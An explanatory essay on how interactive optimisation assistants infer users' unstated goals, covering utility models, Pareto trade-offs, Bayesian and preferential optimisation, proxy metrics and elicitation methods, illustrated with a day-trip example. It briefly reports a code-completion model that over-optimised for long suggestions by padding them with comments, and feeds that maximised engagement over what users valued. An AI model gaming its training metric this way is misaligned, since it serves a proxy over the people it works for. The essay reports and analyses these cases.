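# Inferring a user's unstated goals in interactive optimisation assistants

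## What an optimisation assistant does and what it needs to know

An optimisation assistant searches over possible changes to a person's work and suggests some of them, leaving the decisions to the person. The work might be a bridge, a staff timetable or a delivery plan. A smaller example is planning a day trip in a city the traveller has never visited. The traveller has a map, a list of sights and a rough draft of the day. Next to the map, the assistant suggests one specific change, such as adding a museum or dropping a church, which the traveller can accept, alter or ignore. This example comes from *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* (De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski, 2021), which uses it to demonstrate a framework for AI-assisted design.

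The assistant cannot search without some measure of a good day. The traveller has one too, but has probably not stated it and may not be able to.

### The suggestion loop

The assistant starts from the current design, here the draft trip. It scores the changes it could propose and shows the user one that scores well. It then uses the user's response to revise its estimate of what the user wants. The next round starts from the draft as it now stands. The response can be more than a yes or no. For example, a traveller might ignore a suggested museum and add a café, which also gives the assistant evidence about what they want.

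*Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger version for professional tools, which grew out of health professionals' comments on software for planning prostate cancer treatment. In one part of the loop, the user works on solutions by comparing several, improving one by hand, or locking the parts that are already good and having the software rework the rest. In another part, the user revises the problem itself by adding, removing or changing requirements. A tool needs both because a user can dislike a result for two reasons. The software may have searched badly, in which case more searching helps, or it may have found an excellent answer to the wrong problem, in which case more searching doesn't help and can take the draft further from what the user had in mind.

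### Why the goal is often unstated

The user's goal is what they want from the result. An unstated goal is a part of that goal that the user has not expressed.

Few travellers would think to ask for a day that does not exhaust them, and software can easily fail to provide one. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on planning trips over several turns of conversation. The strongest overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from February 2026, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on each of dates, hotels, party size and budget. It scored only 0.39 on comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had some problem of pace, such as a crammed schedule, too little rest or tight connections. The models could read a profile of each traveller, so this was partly a failure to use information they already had. Language models also played the travellers who judged how tiring each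 plan was, so the fatigue scores are simulated. It is still plausible that assistants meet explicit requirements but miss softer wishes that nobody repeats.

Users express other wishes indirectly. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three habits of people making requests: they start before they have fully worked out what they want, they reveal it bit by bit, and they hint. In one example from its test set, a traveller hints at a preference for direct flights by mentioning a tightly packed schedule and a liking for routes with little transit time.

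A goal is hardest to infer when the user has not formed it yet. For example, a tourist may not know how many museums are too many, or whether a third would be fine with some shopping in between. De Peuter and colleagues point out that people answer such questions by trying things, so the goal takes shape during the work. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly notes that people who know little about a problem can give misleading answers when they state their preferences in advance, and that alternating between searching and asking lets them learn what is feasible.

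*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, defines implicit preferences as ones the user knows but the assistant cannot observe without drawing them out. This definition covers the wish for a restful day, but not a taste that the traveller will acquire only after seeing the second museum on the map, which no earlier question could reveal.

### Utility, objectives and constraints

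A utility function describes a user's goal by giving every possible result a number, higher for results the user likes better. Nobody could list all these numbers, because a city with 100 sights allows about 10^30 different selections of stops. The function has to calculate them from a few features of a trip, such as cost, walking time and time spent at the sights.

Optimisation software works from a mathematical model of the problem. Liu and colleagues give its parts as decision variables, the quantities the software can set; an objective function, which measures how good a solution is; and constraints, which restrict the variables' values. For the trip, the decision variables record whether each sight is included. A constraint might limit the day to twelve hours, and the objective might be the number of sights minus a penalty for walking. The solutions that satisfy every constraint form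 the feasible set. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, write the task as finding the x in that set with the largest f(x).

An assistant can model the same wish as a constraint or as a penalty in the objective. Suppose the traveller says "not too much walking", which doesn't make clear which is right. If the assistant sets a limit of five kilometres, a day with 4.9 kilometres of walking is just as acceptable as a day with one. If it uses a penalty instead, every extra kilometre counts against a plan, but enough good sights can outweigh the walking.

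An objective function and the user's utility function both assign a number to a trip, but the objective function is part of the software, while the utility function describes the user's preferences. The assistant's representation of the user's goal is its goal model, which is explicit if the user supplied it and inferred if the assistant estimated it from evidence. The assistant's criterion is the quantity it actually maximises when it picks suggestions, which may not match the user's goal. Liu and colleagues note that a mathematical model necessarily simplifies the real problem, and they give this as a main reason to keep a person involved.

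### Trade-offs between several objectives

Most trips have more than one objective. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for such problems, gives the standard definition, in which a feasible solution is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible solution is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Say the objectives are sights seen and hours of free time. A trip with six sights and one free hour is efficient, and so is a trip with four sights and three free hours, because neither is better than the other on both objectives. A trip with four sights and two free hours is not efficient, because the traveller could see the same number of sights and have an extra free hour.

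Removing the inefficient solutions shortens the list but does not choose a solution from it. The remaining solutions are all equally good mathematically, though a person will usually like some better than others. The filter also removes fewer solutions as the number of objectives grows, because with many objectives nearly every solution is efficient.

A common way to choose one answer is to add the objectives together with weights. The six-sight trip then scores higher if a free hour counts for less than one sight, and the four-sight trip does if it counts for more. The choice depends on a single number, the weight of a free hour relative to a sight, which travellers rarely volunteer.

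The filter also treats more of each objective as always better (or always worse), but people's preferences often don't work that way. Suppose a traveller likes three stops best and finds five a chore. By the filter's definition, a five-stop trip with two hours in parks beats a three-stop trip with the same time in parks, so the filter removes the trip this traveller would have picked. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) works through six simplified design problems and finds that selecting from the Pareto-efficient designs misses the best-liked one in three of them. In two of the three, someone's liking for a quantity peaked in the middle of its range. In the third, that was true of one quantity, and for the other, two people's conflicting preferences combined into a curve that both rose and fell.

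### Searching when the score is unknown

Unlike in the example so far, the software often cannot compute a trip's score and may have to ask the traveller how good the trip is. Bayesian optimisation is a search method for this situation. It keeps a probabilistic estimate of the unknown scoring function, uses the estimate to choose the next point to try, and updates the estimate with the result.

The estimate is usually a Gaussian process. This treats the unknown score as a random function in which the scores of any finite set of trips have a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. A second function, the kernel, sets how strongly the scores of two trips are correlated, and the correlation is usually stronger for similar trips. If the traveller rates a morning of galleries highly, the estimate rises for other gallery-heavy trips and becomes less uncertain, while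 the estimate for a day of hiking hardly changes. The method therefore gives each trip a predicted score and a measure of the uncertainty in that prediction.

The acquisition function uses these two numbers to score how worthwhile each candidate would be to try, balancing expected quality (exploitation) against uncertainty (exploration). The method then tries the candidate with the highest score. Yu and colleagues describe several versions, which can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose the best trip so far was rated 7. A new gallery trip has a predicted rating of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A river trip, unlike anything the traveller has rated, has a predicted rating of 6 with a standard deviation of 2.

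- Probability of improvement asks how likely the new trip is to beat the best so far. It favours the galleries, 50% to 31%.
- Expected improvement averages the size of the gain and counts a failure as zero. It favours the river, 0.40 to 0.20.
- The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. With a multiple of 1 it favours the river, 8 to 7.5. With a multiple of 0.2 it favours the galleries, 7.1 to 6.4.

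The method suits problems where each trial is expensive, and laboratories use it for catalysts and antibodies. Even so, the five case studies in the same tutorial each allowed 100 or 200 trials, run on computer stand-ins for the real experiments. A traveller choosing a day trip won't rate 200 options. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) observes that for some tasks the quality function exists only in the user's mind, and that it is unrealistic to expect precise numbers. Preferential Bayesian optimisation avoids the need for precise numbers by learning from preferences instead of scores.

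### A rule for imperfect choices

To learn from a choice, an assistant needs a model of how choices depend on utility. People sometimes overlook things, or barely care which of two cafés they end up in, so the simplest model, that they always take the option they value most, is inaccurate.

The usual repair is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options more likely without making them certain. If u(a) is the utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is

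P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b, including a itself. The sum only makes the probabilities add up to one, so a shorter form is that P(a) is proportional to exp(β × u(a)). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this rule to put many sorts of human feedback into one framework, from comparisons to switching a robot off.

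The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. If two options differ in utility by 1, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Only differences in utility matter, so adding 10 to every option's utility changes nothing. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so we can predict choice probabilities from utilities only if β is also fixed.

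With two options, a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β × u(a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(a) − u(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Chess ratings use another form of it. The common version sets β to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains.

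*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives why the function is exponential rather than some other rising curve. The first step of the derivation goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other options are available. Let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one option over another when their values differ by d. With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the value of a minus that of b, and d₂ is the value of b minus that of c. If better options must also be more likely, only an exponential function satisfies this equation.

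This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Pitis notes that it fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a museum or a park, and then a second museum, almost identical to the first, is added. The softmax rule gives each option a probability of one third, so the park's probability drops from a half to a third, although the traveller is still deciding between a museum and a park. An assistant that lists five similar museums and one park would have this problem constantly.

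The softmax rule also treats every mistake as random noise around the right answer, but real mistakes have causes, such as not knowing that the museum takes three hours. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but argues that inferring people's preferences accurately requires richer models of their limits. Softmax is still a reasonable place to start, mainly because it is simple and has one adjustable number.

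### The day trip in numbers

Suppose the traveller has a draft trip and the assistant is considering three changes to it. The traveller might want to see as much as possible, or might want an unhurried day. The table gives the utility of each change in both cases, relative to leaving the draft alone.

| Possible change | Wants to see as much as possible | Wants an unhurried day |
|---|---|---|
| A: add a large museum | +4 | −3 |
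| B: add a park | +2 | +1 |
| C: drop a stop | −2 | +3 |
| No change | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented for illustration, and I use the same ones in the later steps of the trip. Each value is for one change made on its own to the current draft. The values do not simply add up, since a traveller who has just dropped a stop might have more patience for a museum. The museum is the best change for one traveller and the worst for the other, yet both could have opened with the same request, "Help me plan a nice day."

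## Finding out whose criterion the suggestions serve

Suppose the assistant suggests the museum to the traveller who wants an unhurried day. Its developers may have built it to fill the day, or trained it to suggest whatever people tend to accept. The traveller may have asked for more art without mentioning the pace. Or the assistant may be unsure about the traveller's taste and be suggesting the museum to learn more. The suggestion looks the same in all four cases, but each needs a different fix.

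### An objective built into the tool

Developers of design tools often decide what a good result is before anyone uses them. *DesignScape* (O'Donovan, Agarwala and Hertzmann, 2015), for example, helps beginners lay out posters and cards by searching for layouts that score well on a fixed set of design principles, such as symmetry, alignment and avoiding overlap.

Todi, Weir and Oulasvirta (2017), in *Sketchplorer*, give the formula for a similar tool, which suggests layouts for web pages and menus while a designer sketches them. The tool looks for a layout with a low value of

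U = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅,

where each S is a penalty between 0 and 1 and the weights w add up to 1. The five penalties come from models of visual clutter, how easily people find things on a screen, how quickly they can point to them, how well the elements fit a grid, and how well the colours go together.

Both tools respond to the user. Sketchplorer infers from the sketch which elements the page contains and how they are grouped. DesignScape lets users lock an element in place, and if they line up two elements, its suggestions keep them lined up. But this input mostly specifies what the layout contains and which parts to keep, and does little to change what counts as an improvement. Someone making a deliberately crooked poster for a punk concert would probably keep getting suggestions to straighten it. Todi and colleagues accept that the software may not account for what a layout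 means, and they rely on the designer to pick the suggestions that make sense.

A built-in objective often agrees with the user's goal, since people usually misalign text boxes by accident. O'Donovan and colleagues tested this by having beginners make layouts and other beginners compare them in pairs. When a layout's maker had accepted at least one suggestion, raters preferred it to a layout made without suggestions 57.7% of the time. The figure was 63.4% for a version of the tool that moved elements automatically.

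However, the raters judged how good the layouts were, not whether they were what their makers wanted. When 40 people tried both the automatic version and the plain tool, 60% preferred the plain tool, as did 59% in a matching study of the version with suggestions. Those margins could be due to chance, and the average ratings of the tools hardly differed. Still, people did not clearly prefer the tools that produced the better-rated layouts, and many who chose the plain tool said it gave them more control.

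In the day trip example, a developer who assumes that tourists want to see as much as possible in effect builds the utilities of such a traveller into the assistant, which will then always suggest A, the museum. For a traveller who wants an unhurried day, A is worth 3 less than leaving the draft alone and 6 less than C, dropping a stop. Rejecting A doesn't help, because nothing the traveller does changes the assistant's scores.

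### A partial request treated as the whole goal

Even an assistant that takes its criterion from the user can get it wrong if the user states one requirement and the optimiser treats everything else as free to change. Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed (2023), in *MCD*, show this with a tool that searches for changes to an existing design that meet the user's requirements. They started from a steel road bike frame, made three increasingly complete requests, and looked at a varied sample of three frames from the results of each. The safety factor in the table is the load a frame can bear divided by the load it is expected to carry, so a frame with a factor below 1 should fail.

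| Request | Average mass | Average safety factor | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original frame) | 4.26 kg | 1.24 | Steel |
| Under 3 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.52 | Steel |
| Under 3 kg, safety factor at least 1.5 | 2.3 kg | 1.8 | Aluminium or titanium |
| The same, without changing the material | 2.7 kg | 1.9 | Steel |

The first request produced frames that were lighter than necessary and too weak to ride. Adding the safety requirement fixed that, but all three frames now used a different metal, which would probably cost much more. Nobody had mentioned cost, and the software had no model of it. Locking the material solved this problem, and the search still found light, strong frames. The software could have found such frames from the start if the request had included both constraints.

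MCD has some protection against unstated requirements, though it did not protect the frame's strength in the first request. Besides meeting the request, MCD favours designs that stay close to the original, change few features and resemble known designs. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this enforces some constraints implicitly, because a design that resembles proven ones is more likely to work. This argument is reasonable, and a small change to a draft trip will usually leave lunch intact for the same reason.

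One reason is that the tool measures closeness by a design's features, not by their consequences. For a numerical feature, such as a tube's thickness, it divides the change by the feature's range. For a category, such as the material, any change counts as 1. It then averages these values across all features to get the distance. This frame has 37 features, so switching from steel to titanium adds only 1/37, or about 0.03, to the distance, however much titanium costs.

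One remedy is to let users add requirements as they notice problems, as in the loop that Liu and colleagues describe. But they point out that software limited to linear constraints cannot accept a non-linear one, and that people without training in optimisation may struggle with abstract constraints. Users also have to notice the problem. They can see from the label that a frame is titanium, but a traveller may not find out that a planned day is exhausting until the trip itself.

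### A measurement that stands in for the goal

An assistant cannot directly observe how much a result is worth to the user, but it can measure clicks, time spent and accepted suggestions. Developers often optimise one of these instead. Much of the evidence on the effects of doing so comes from social media feeds. Feeds choose posts rather than changes to someone's work, but they also learn from what their users do.

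Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They model each user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treat the reflective side's preferences as the real ones.

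After each item in the feed, the reflective side is still interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective side has lost interest, it would like to leave, but after each item there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected utility to the reflective side, S, are

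T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the time when the user is interested, and the second covers the time when they stay on impulse. Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session is then 5 items long and has a utility of 5. The platform could double the length of the session in two ways:

- It could raise q to 0.9 with more interesting content. The session is then 10 items long and has a utility of 10.
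- It could raise p to 5/6 with more moreish content. The session is again 10 items long, but its utility is 0.

A platform that only measures session length cannot tell these apart. If it raises p any further, visiting becomes worse than staying away, so the user quits. Engagement would climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the failure does not depend on greed. Real platforms also have commercial reasons to favour engagement, as the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) pointed out. Engagement is not always misleading, however. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, more moreish content is also more valuable, and engagement and utility rise together up to a point.

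In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the top ten tweets from Twitter's ranking, which predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

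Users rated tweets from Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets from the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological feed's. The ranking also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured one moment, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other users or platforms.

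Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user said they liked best. It was less angry, but it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and about as much hostility towards that side. This may be bad for politics, but the feed matched what users said they wanted. So an assistant can serve its user's goal and still do something that other people have reason to dislike.

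What goes wrong depends on which behaviour the system counts. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), with data from autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their stated values, while the algorithm tended to amplify posts that went against those values (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's former head of product said that the company has since given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post is from a friend, and that this greatly reduced the problem.

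Suggestion tools have the same difficulty. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. During later training, an early version over-optimised for longer suggestions and padded them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for this padding.

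The day trip shows why acceptance can mislead. Suppose the traveller who wants an unhurried day would accept a park 80% of the time but dropping a stop only 40% of the time, because giving up something already on the plan feels like a loss. An assistant that maximises acceptance suggests the park, which is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average. Suggesting that they drop a stop would be worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

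### The need for information

An assistant that learns from the user's responses has a reason to make suggestions that it doesn't expect the user to like. The upper-confidence-bound rule described earlier makes this explicit. It scores each option as

score = mean + k × standard deviation,

where k sets how much uncertainty counts in an option's favour. Say k = 2. An option with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 9, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 7. The user therefore sees the option that the assistant expects to be worse.

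*BO as Assistant* (Koyama and Goto, 2022) uses rules of this kind to help designers who are adjusting sliders, for example to correct the colours of a photo. The tool estimates the designer's goal from how they move the sliders, without any built-in standard for a good photo, and shows three suggestions next to the work. At first its estimate is uncertain for almost all settings, so the suggestions are far from any the designer has tried. After several adjustments, some of the suggestions are settings it predicts the designer will like.

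Koyama and Goto give several reasons for exploring like this. A designer who has found a decent setting may stop looking even though a better one exists. Even an unattractive suggestion shows the designer what is possible, which can make them more confident in what they already have. The assistant also learns more about the designer's goal from their response, so it can make better suggestions later.

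This defence works best when the user can compare the options. In the example with k = 2, suppose the two true utilities are independent and normally distributed around their predictions. The uncertain option then has about a 26% chance of being better. A user who sees both options and can tell which is better gets an average utility of 5.5, compared with 5 from the safer option alone. A user who sees only the uncertain option and accepts it gets an average of 3.

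Exploration also fades with use, at least if the user's goal stays the same, because the standard deviations shrink as the assistant learns and the scores approach the predicted utilities. The error in a built-in objective does not shrink with use.

### Whether the user can just ignore bad suggestions

Koyama and Goto argue that a wrong estimate of the goal does no harm in their tool, because the designer can always ignore the suggestions. In O'Donovan and colleagues' study, people used no suggestions in 34% of the layouts they made with the suggestion tool. In the day trip example, an unhurried traveller who ignores the museum keeps the original draft and scores 0 instead of −3.

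But the user has to look at a suggestion before rejecting it, which takes attention. It may not take much, since beginners spent 2.43 minutes per layout with suggestions and 2.41 without. But some of them felt that the suggestions limited their creativity, and one found the suggestions so good that making something really different no longer seemed possible. A suggestion can influence people who never accept it, and over time suggestions may change what those people want.

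The user also has to recognise that a suggestion is bad. One of the bike frames from the first request had a safety factor of 0.27, which a designer might not notice without a simulation. A traveller may accept the museum without knowing how long a visit takes. The people who most need an assistant's help are often the least able to spot its mistakes. When a tool makes changes automatically, as one version of DesignScape did, users have to undo a bad change rather than ignore it.

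The most serious gap in the defence is that users cannot respond to options they never see. The unhurried traveller can reject the museum every time and still never be offered the option of dropping a stop, which would have been worth +3. Some tools hide options by design. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 logged interactions to study which suggestions programmers accept, so that a tool can remove the ones they would probably reject. This saves attention, but programmers cannot correct a wrong prediction about a suggestion they never see.

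Liu and colleagues recommend showing a gallery of solutions and generating new ones that differ a lot from those already in it. This helps if the assistant's criterion is roughly right. But they also want the new solutions to score well on the objective function, and an assistant built to fill the day would score dropping a stop at −2, so the gallery would not include that option.

### Telling the causes apart

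Sometimes the criterion is public, as with Sketchplorer's formula. Otherwise, people have to work it out from how the suggestions change. The table gives a test for each cause of these changes.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in objective | Use the assistant with two opposite goals, and reject suggestions accordingly | The suggestions stay much the same |
| Partial request | State the missing requirement | The suggestions now meet it, though something else unmentioned may get worse |
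| Stand-in measurement | Ask users later whether they are glad they accepted | The measurement improves but their answers do not |
| Need for information | Set k to 0, or give more feedback | The strange suggestions become rarer |

A user can run the first two tests alone. The third usually requires data from many users. Only a developer can change k, but a user can check whether strange suggestions fade after a few rounds of feedback.

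The causes can also occur together. If a traveller asks for a slower day and the assistant has no way to represent pace, the request was incomplete and the objective is also built in. Stating the requirement will change nothing until a developer adds pace to the model. Even then, the traveller has to realise that pace is what's missing, and may not do so unless the assistant asks.

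## Asking for the goal with ratings, comparisons and target values

Elicitation means asking the user questions to learn the goal. The assistant could ask the traveller how many sights a free hour is worth, how many free hours the day should have, or which of two plans looks better. The exchange rate between sights and free hours is the hardest to give, but it goes straight into an objective function. Choosing between two plans is much easier, but each choice reveals little, so the assistant has to estimate the goal from many choices.

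| Format and example answer | What the user must know | What the answer reveals | The next suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: "A free hour is worth two sights" | The exchange rate between objectives | That rate, for all plans | The plan with the highest weighted sum |
| Target levels: "Four sights, three free hours" | Roughly what is possible | Which trade-offs are of interest | The plan that falls least short of the target, or beats it by most |
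| Classification: "More free time, fewer sights is fine" | What is wrong with the current plan | Directions of change, sometimes with limits | A plan that moves in those directions |
| Rating: "7 out of 10" | A scale that stays the same | The value of one plan | One that resembles highly rated plans, or is still uncertain |
| Choice: "This one, not that one" | Which of two plans is better | Which of two utilities is higher | One that resembles the plans chosen so far, or is still uncertain |
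| Ranking: "This one, then that one, then the other" | The order of several plans | Several comparisons at once | As with a choice, but after fewer rounds |

### Weights and the plans they miss

The right weights depend on the units. Suppose a traveller says sights and money matter equally, and the assistant gives both a weight of 1, so a plan's score is the number of sights minus the cost in euros. Adding a museum with a €15 ticket then lowers the score by 14, and the assistant would leave out any sight that costs more than €1. *ParetoChat* notes that weights can be hard to interpret for this reason, even when people are willing to supply them.

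People may also be wrong about their own weights. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, describe an early elicitation tool called ARNAULD. They connected it to software that designs user interfaces, for example by choosing whether a volume control should be a slider or a menu. This software used more than forty weights, which its developers had been setting by hand. In a small trial, two developers who knew the software well set the weights by hand and then used ARNAULD to compare pairs of designs. Their choices contradicted their own weights 26% and 22% of the time.

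Even a user who could state any weights exactly might never see the plan they want. Suppose there are three plans, scored out of 10 for sightseeing and for rest: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If sightseeing has weight w and rest has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the balanced plan never has the highest sum. If the user moves a slider from sightseeing towards rest, the suggestion switches from (10, 0) to (0, 10) at the halfway point.

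Yet no other plan is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, so it is Pareto-efficient, and a traveller who would hate a day with no rest or no sights would choose it. A weighted sum cannot select it, because an equal mixture of the two extreme plans would score (5, 5), which beats (4, 4), even though nobody can take half of each trip. A balanced plan that scored (6, 6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *ParetoChat* uses the standard term "supported" for efficient solutions that some weighted sum can select.

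Weighted sums remain common partly because, as *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out, solvers for problems with many discrete choices, such as which stops to include, often do not support non-linear objectives.

### Target levels

Instead of weights, the user can give a target for each objective. Together these targets are called a reference point. The assistant then looks for the plan whose worst result, relative to the targets, is as good as possible. If a plan scores a for sightseeing and b for rest, and the target is (4, 4), it maximises

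min(a − 4, b − 4).

The balanced plan scores 0 and both extreme plans score −4, so the assistant suggests the balanced one. The target does not have to be achievable. With a target of (6, 6), the balanced plan scores −2 and both extreme plans score −6. With a target of (9, 1), the scores are −1 for (10, 0), −5 for (4, 4) and −9 for (0, 10), so the assistant suggests the day of sightseeing to this traveller.

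A solver that only accepts linear formulas can still handle this rule. It maximises a new variable t, subject to the constraints that t is at most a − 4 and at most b − 4. The rule gives (4, 4) and (4, 6) the same score, so software usually adds a small multiple of the ordinary sum to break ties. Units still matter, because the rule treats being one sight short and one hour short as equally bad unless the developer rescales them.

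In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let users set both flexible and strict targets. They tested their tool on brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. A clinician might aim for a dose that covers more than 95% of the tumour but refuse anything below 90%, and aim for less than 513 centigrays to the bladder but refuse 601 or more. The tool shows some plans, the clinician adjusts one number, and the tool searches again. It treats each number as a noisy indication of what the clinician wants, so it does not rely too heavily on a hastily set slider.

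An expert used the tool on the records of three past patients, with a 30-minute limit. On a scale where the hospital's approved plan scores 1, plans found with target values averaged 1.11, while those found with two-way choices or rankings averaged between 0.80 and 0.82. This is a large difference, though it comes from three cases. For one patient, the plan found with targets covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan and gave the bladder a lower dose. The expert already knew what a reasonable bladder dose was, but a traveller in an unfamiliar city may not know whether six sights in a day is ambitious.

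Chen and colleagues also asked 21 people to pick AI-generated images for magazine covers. The participants found target values more expressive than two-way choices (4.25 against 3.20 out of 5) and trusted them more, but also found them more work (3.75 against 2.75). The researchers told participants how realistic and vivid the image should be, so the study tested how well people could express a given goal, which is easier than working out their own.

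### Classifying each objective

To set weights or targets, users need some idea of the whole range of possible plans. In NIMBUS, an interactive method from the 1990s, they only say what should change in the current plan. *Classification in NIMBUS*, part of the documentation for the DESDEO software package, lists five classes of objectives: those to improve as far as possible, those to improve up to a given level, those to keep as they are, those that may worsen to a given limit, and those that may change freely.

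Suppose the current plan has six sights, one free hour and a cost of €90. The traveller asks for up to three free hours, allows the number of sights to fall to four, and keeps the cost the same. The assistant might then suggest a plan with four sights and three free hours. According to the NIMBUS help page, one classification can produce up to four new solutions, so the traveller may have several to compare.

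The user must put at least one objective in a class to be improved and at least one in a class that may worsen, because the current plan is Pareto-efficient and nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. This rule can bring out an unstated part of the goal, since a traveller who wants more free time has to decide what to give up for it. However, the classification does not show how many sights the traveller would give up for each extra hour, and the traveller can only classify objectives that the software already has.

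### Learning a utility function from comparisons

Users can rate plans or choose between them without naming any objectives. Ratings are simple to use because they can serve directly as the score in Bayesian optimisation, but users may apply the scale inconsistently. A traveller who gives the first plan a 7 might lower it to a 5 after seeing three better ones. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people are poor at absolute judgements and that their ratings can drift. Asking the user to choose between two plans avoids the need for a scale.

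To learn from choices, the assistant can again model the unknown utility, here called g, as a Gaussian process. The user never reports a value of g, only which of two plans is better. A common model of that choice, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced for this purpose in 2005, is

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is called a probit likelihood. It follows from assuming that the user judges each plan with a normally distributed error of standard deviation λ, so the difference between two judgements has an error of √2 λ. With λ = 1, the user picks the better plan 76% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 92% of the time if they differ by 2. The softmax rule with β = 1 gives 73% and 88%, so the two models behave similarly.

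When the traveller picks a plan with a park over one with a museum, the estimated utility rises for plans like the first and falls for plans like the second. The resulting distribution is not exactly normal, so the software approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities. The assistant then has a predicted utility and an uncertainty for every plan, as it would with ratings.

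Unlike a weighted sum of objectives, this model can represent the preferences of the earlier traveller who likes three stops best, but it usually needs more data than a model with a few weights.

### Choosing the next pair

Some pairs are not worth asking about. If two plans are nearly identical, the answer hardly matters, and if both are terrible, it will not lead to a good suggestion. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the better option:

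E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))].

Suppose two plans each have a predicted utility of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The better one is worth 5 on average if their utilities always rise and fall together, but about 6.1 if they are independent. The rule therefore favours plans that are promising, uncertain and different from each other.

In the day trip example, suppose the assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to want to see as much as possible or to want an unhurried day. The table applies the rule to the earlier utilities.

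| Pair to ask about | Better option if the traveller wants to see a lot | Better option if the traveller wants an unhurried day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum or park | Museum, +4 | Park, +1 | 2.5 |
| Museum or dropping a stop | Museum, +4 | Dropping a stop, +3 | 3.5 |
| Park or dropping a stop | Park, +2 | Dropping a stop, +3 | 2.5 |

Pairs that include leaving the draft alone score 2 or less, so the assistant asks the traveller to choose between the museum and dropping a stop. Before the answer, its best suggestion is the park, which has the highest average utility of any single change. Afterwards, its best suggestion is whichever option the traveller chose, even if travellers give the wrong answer 10% of the time.

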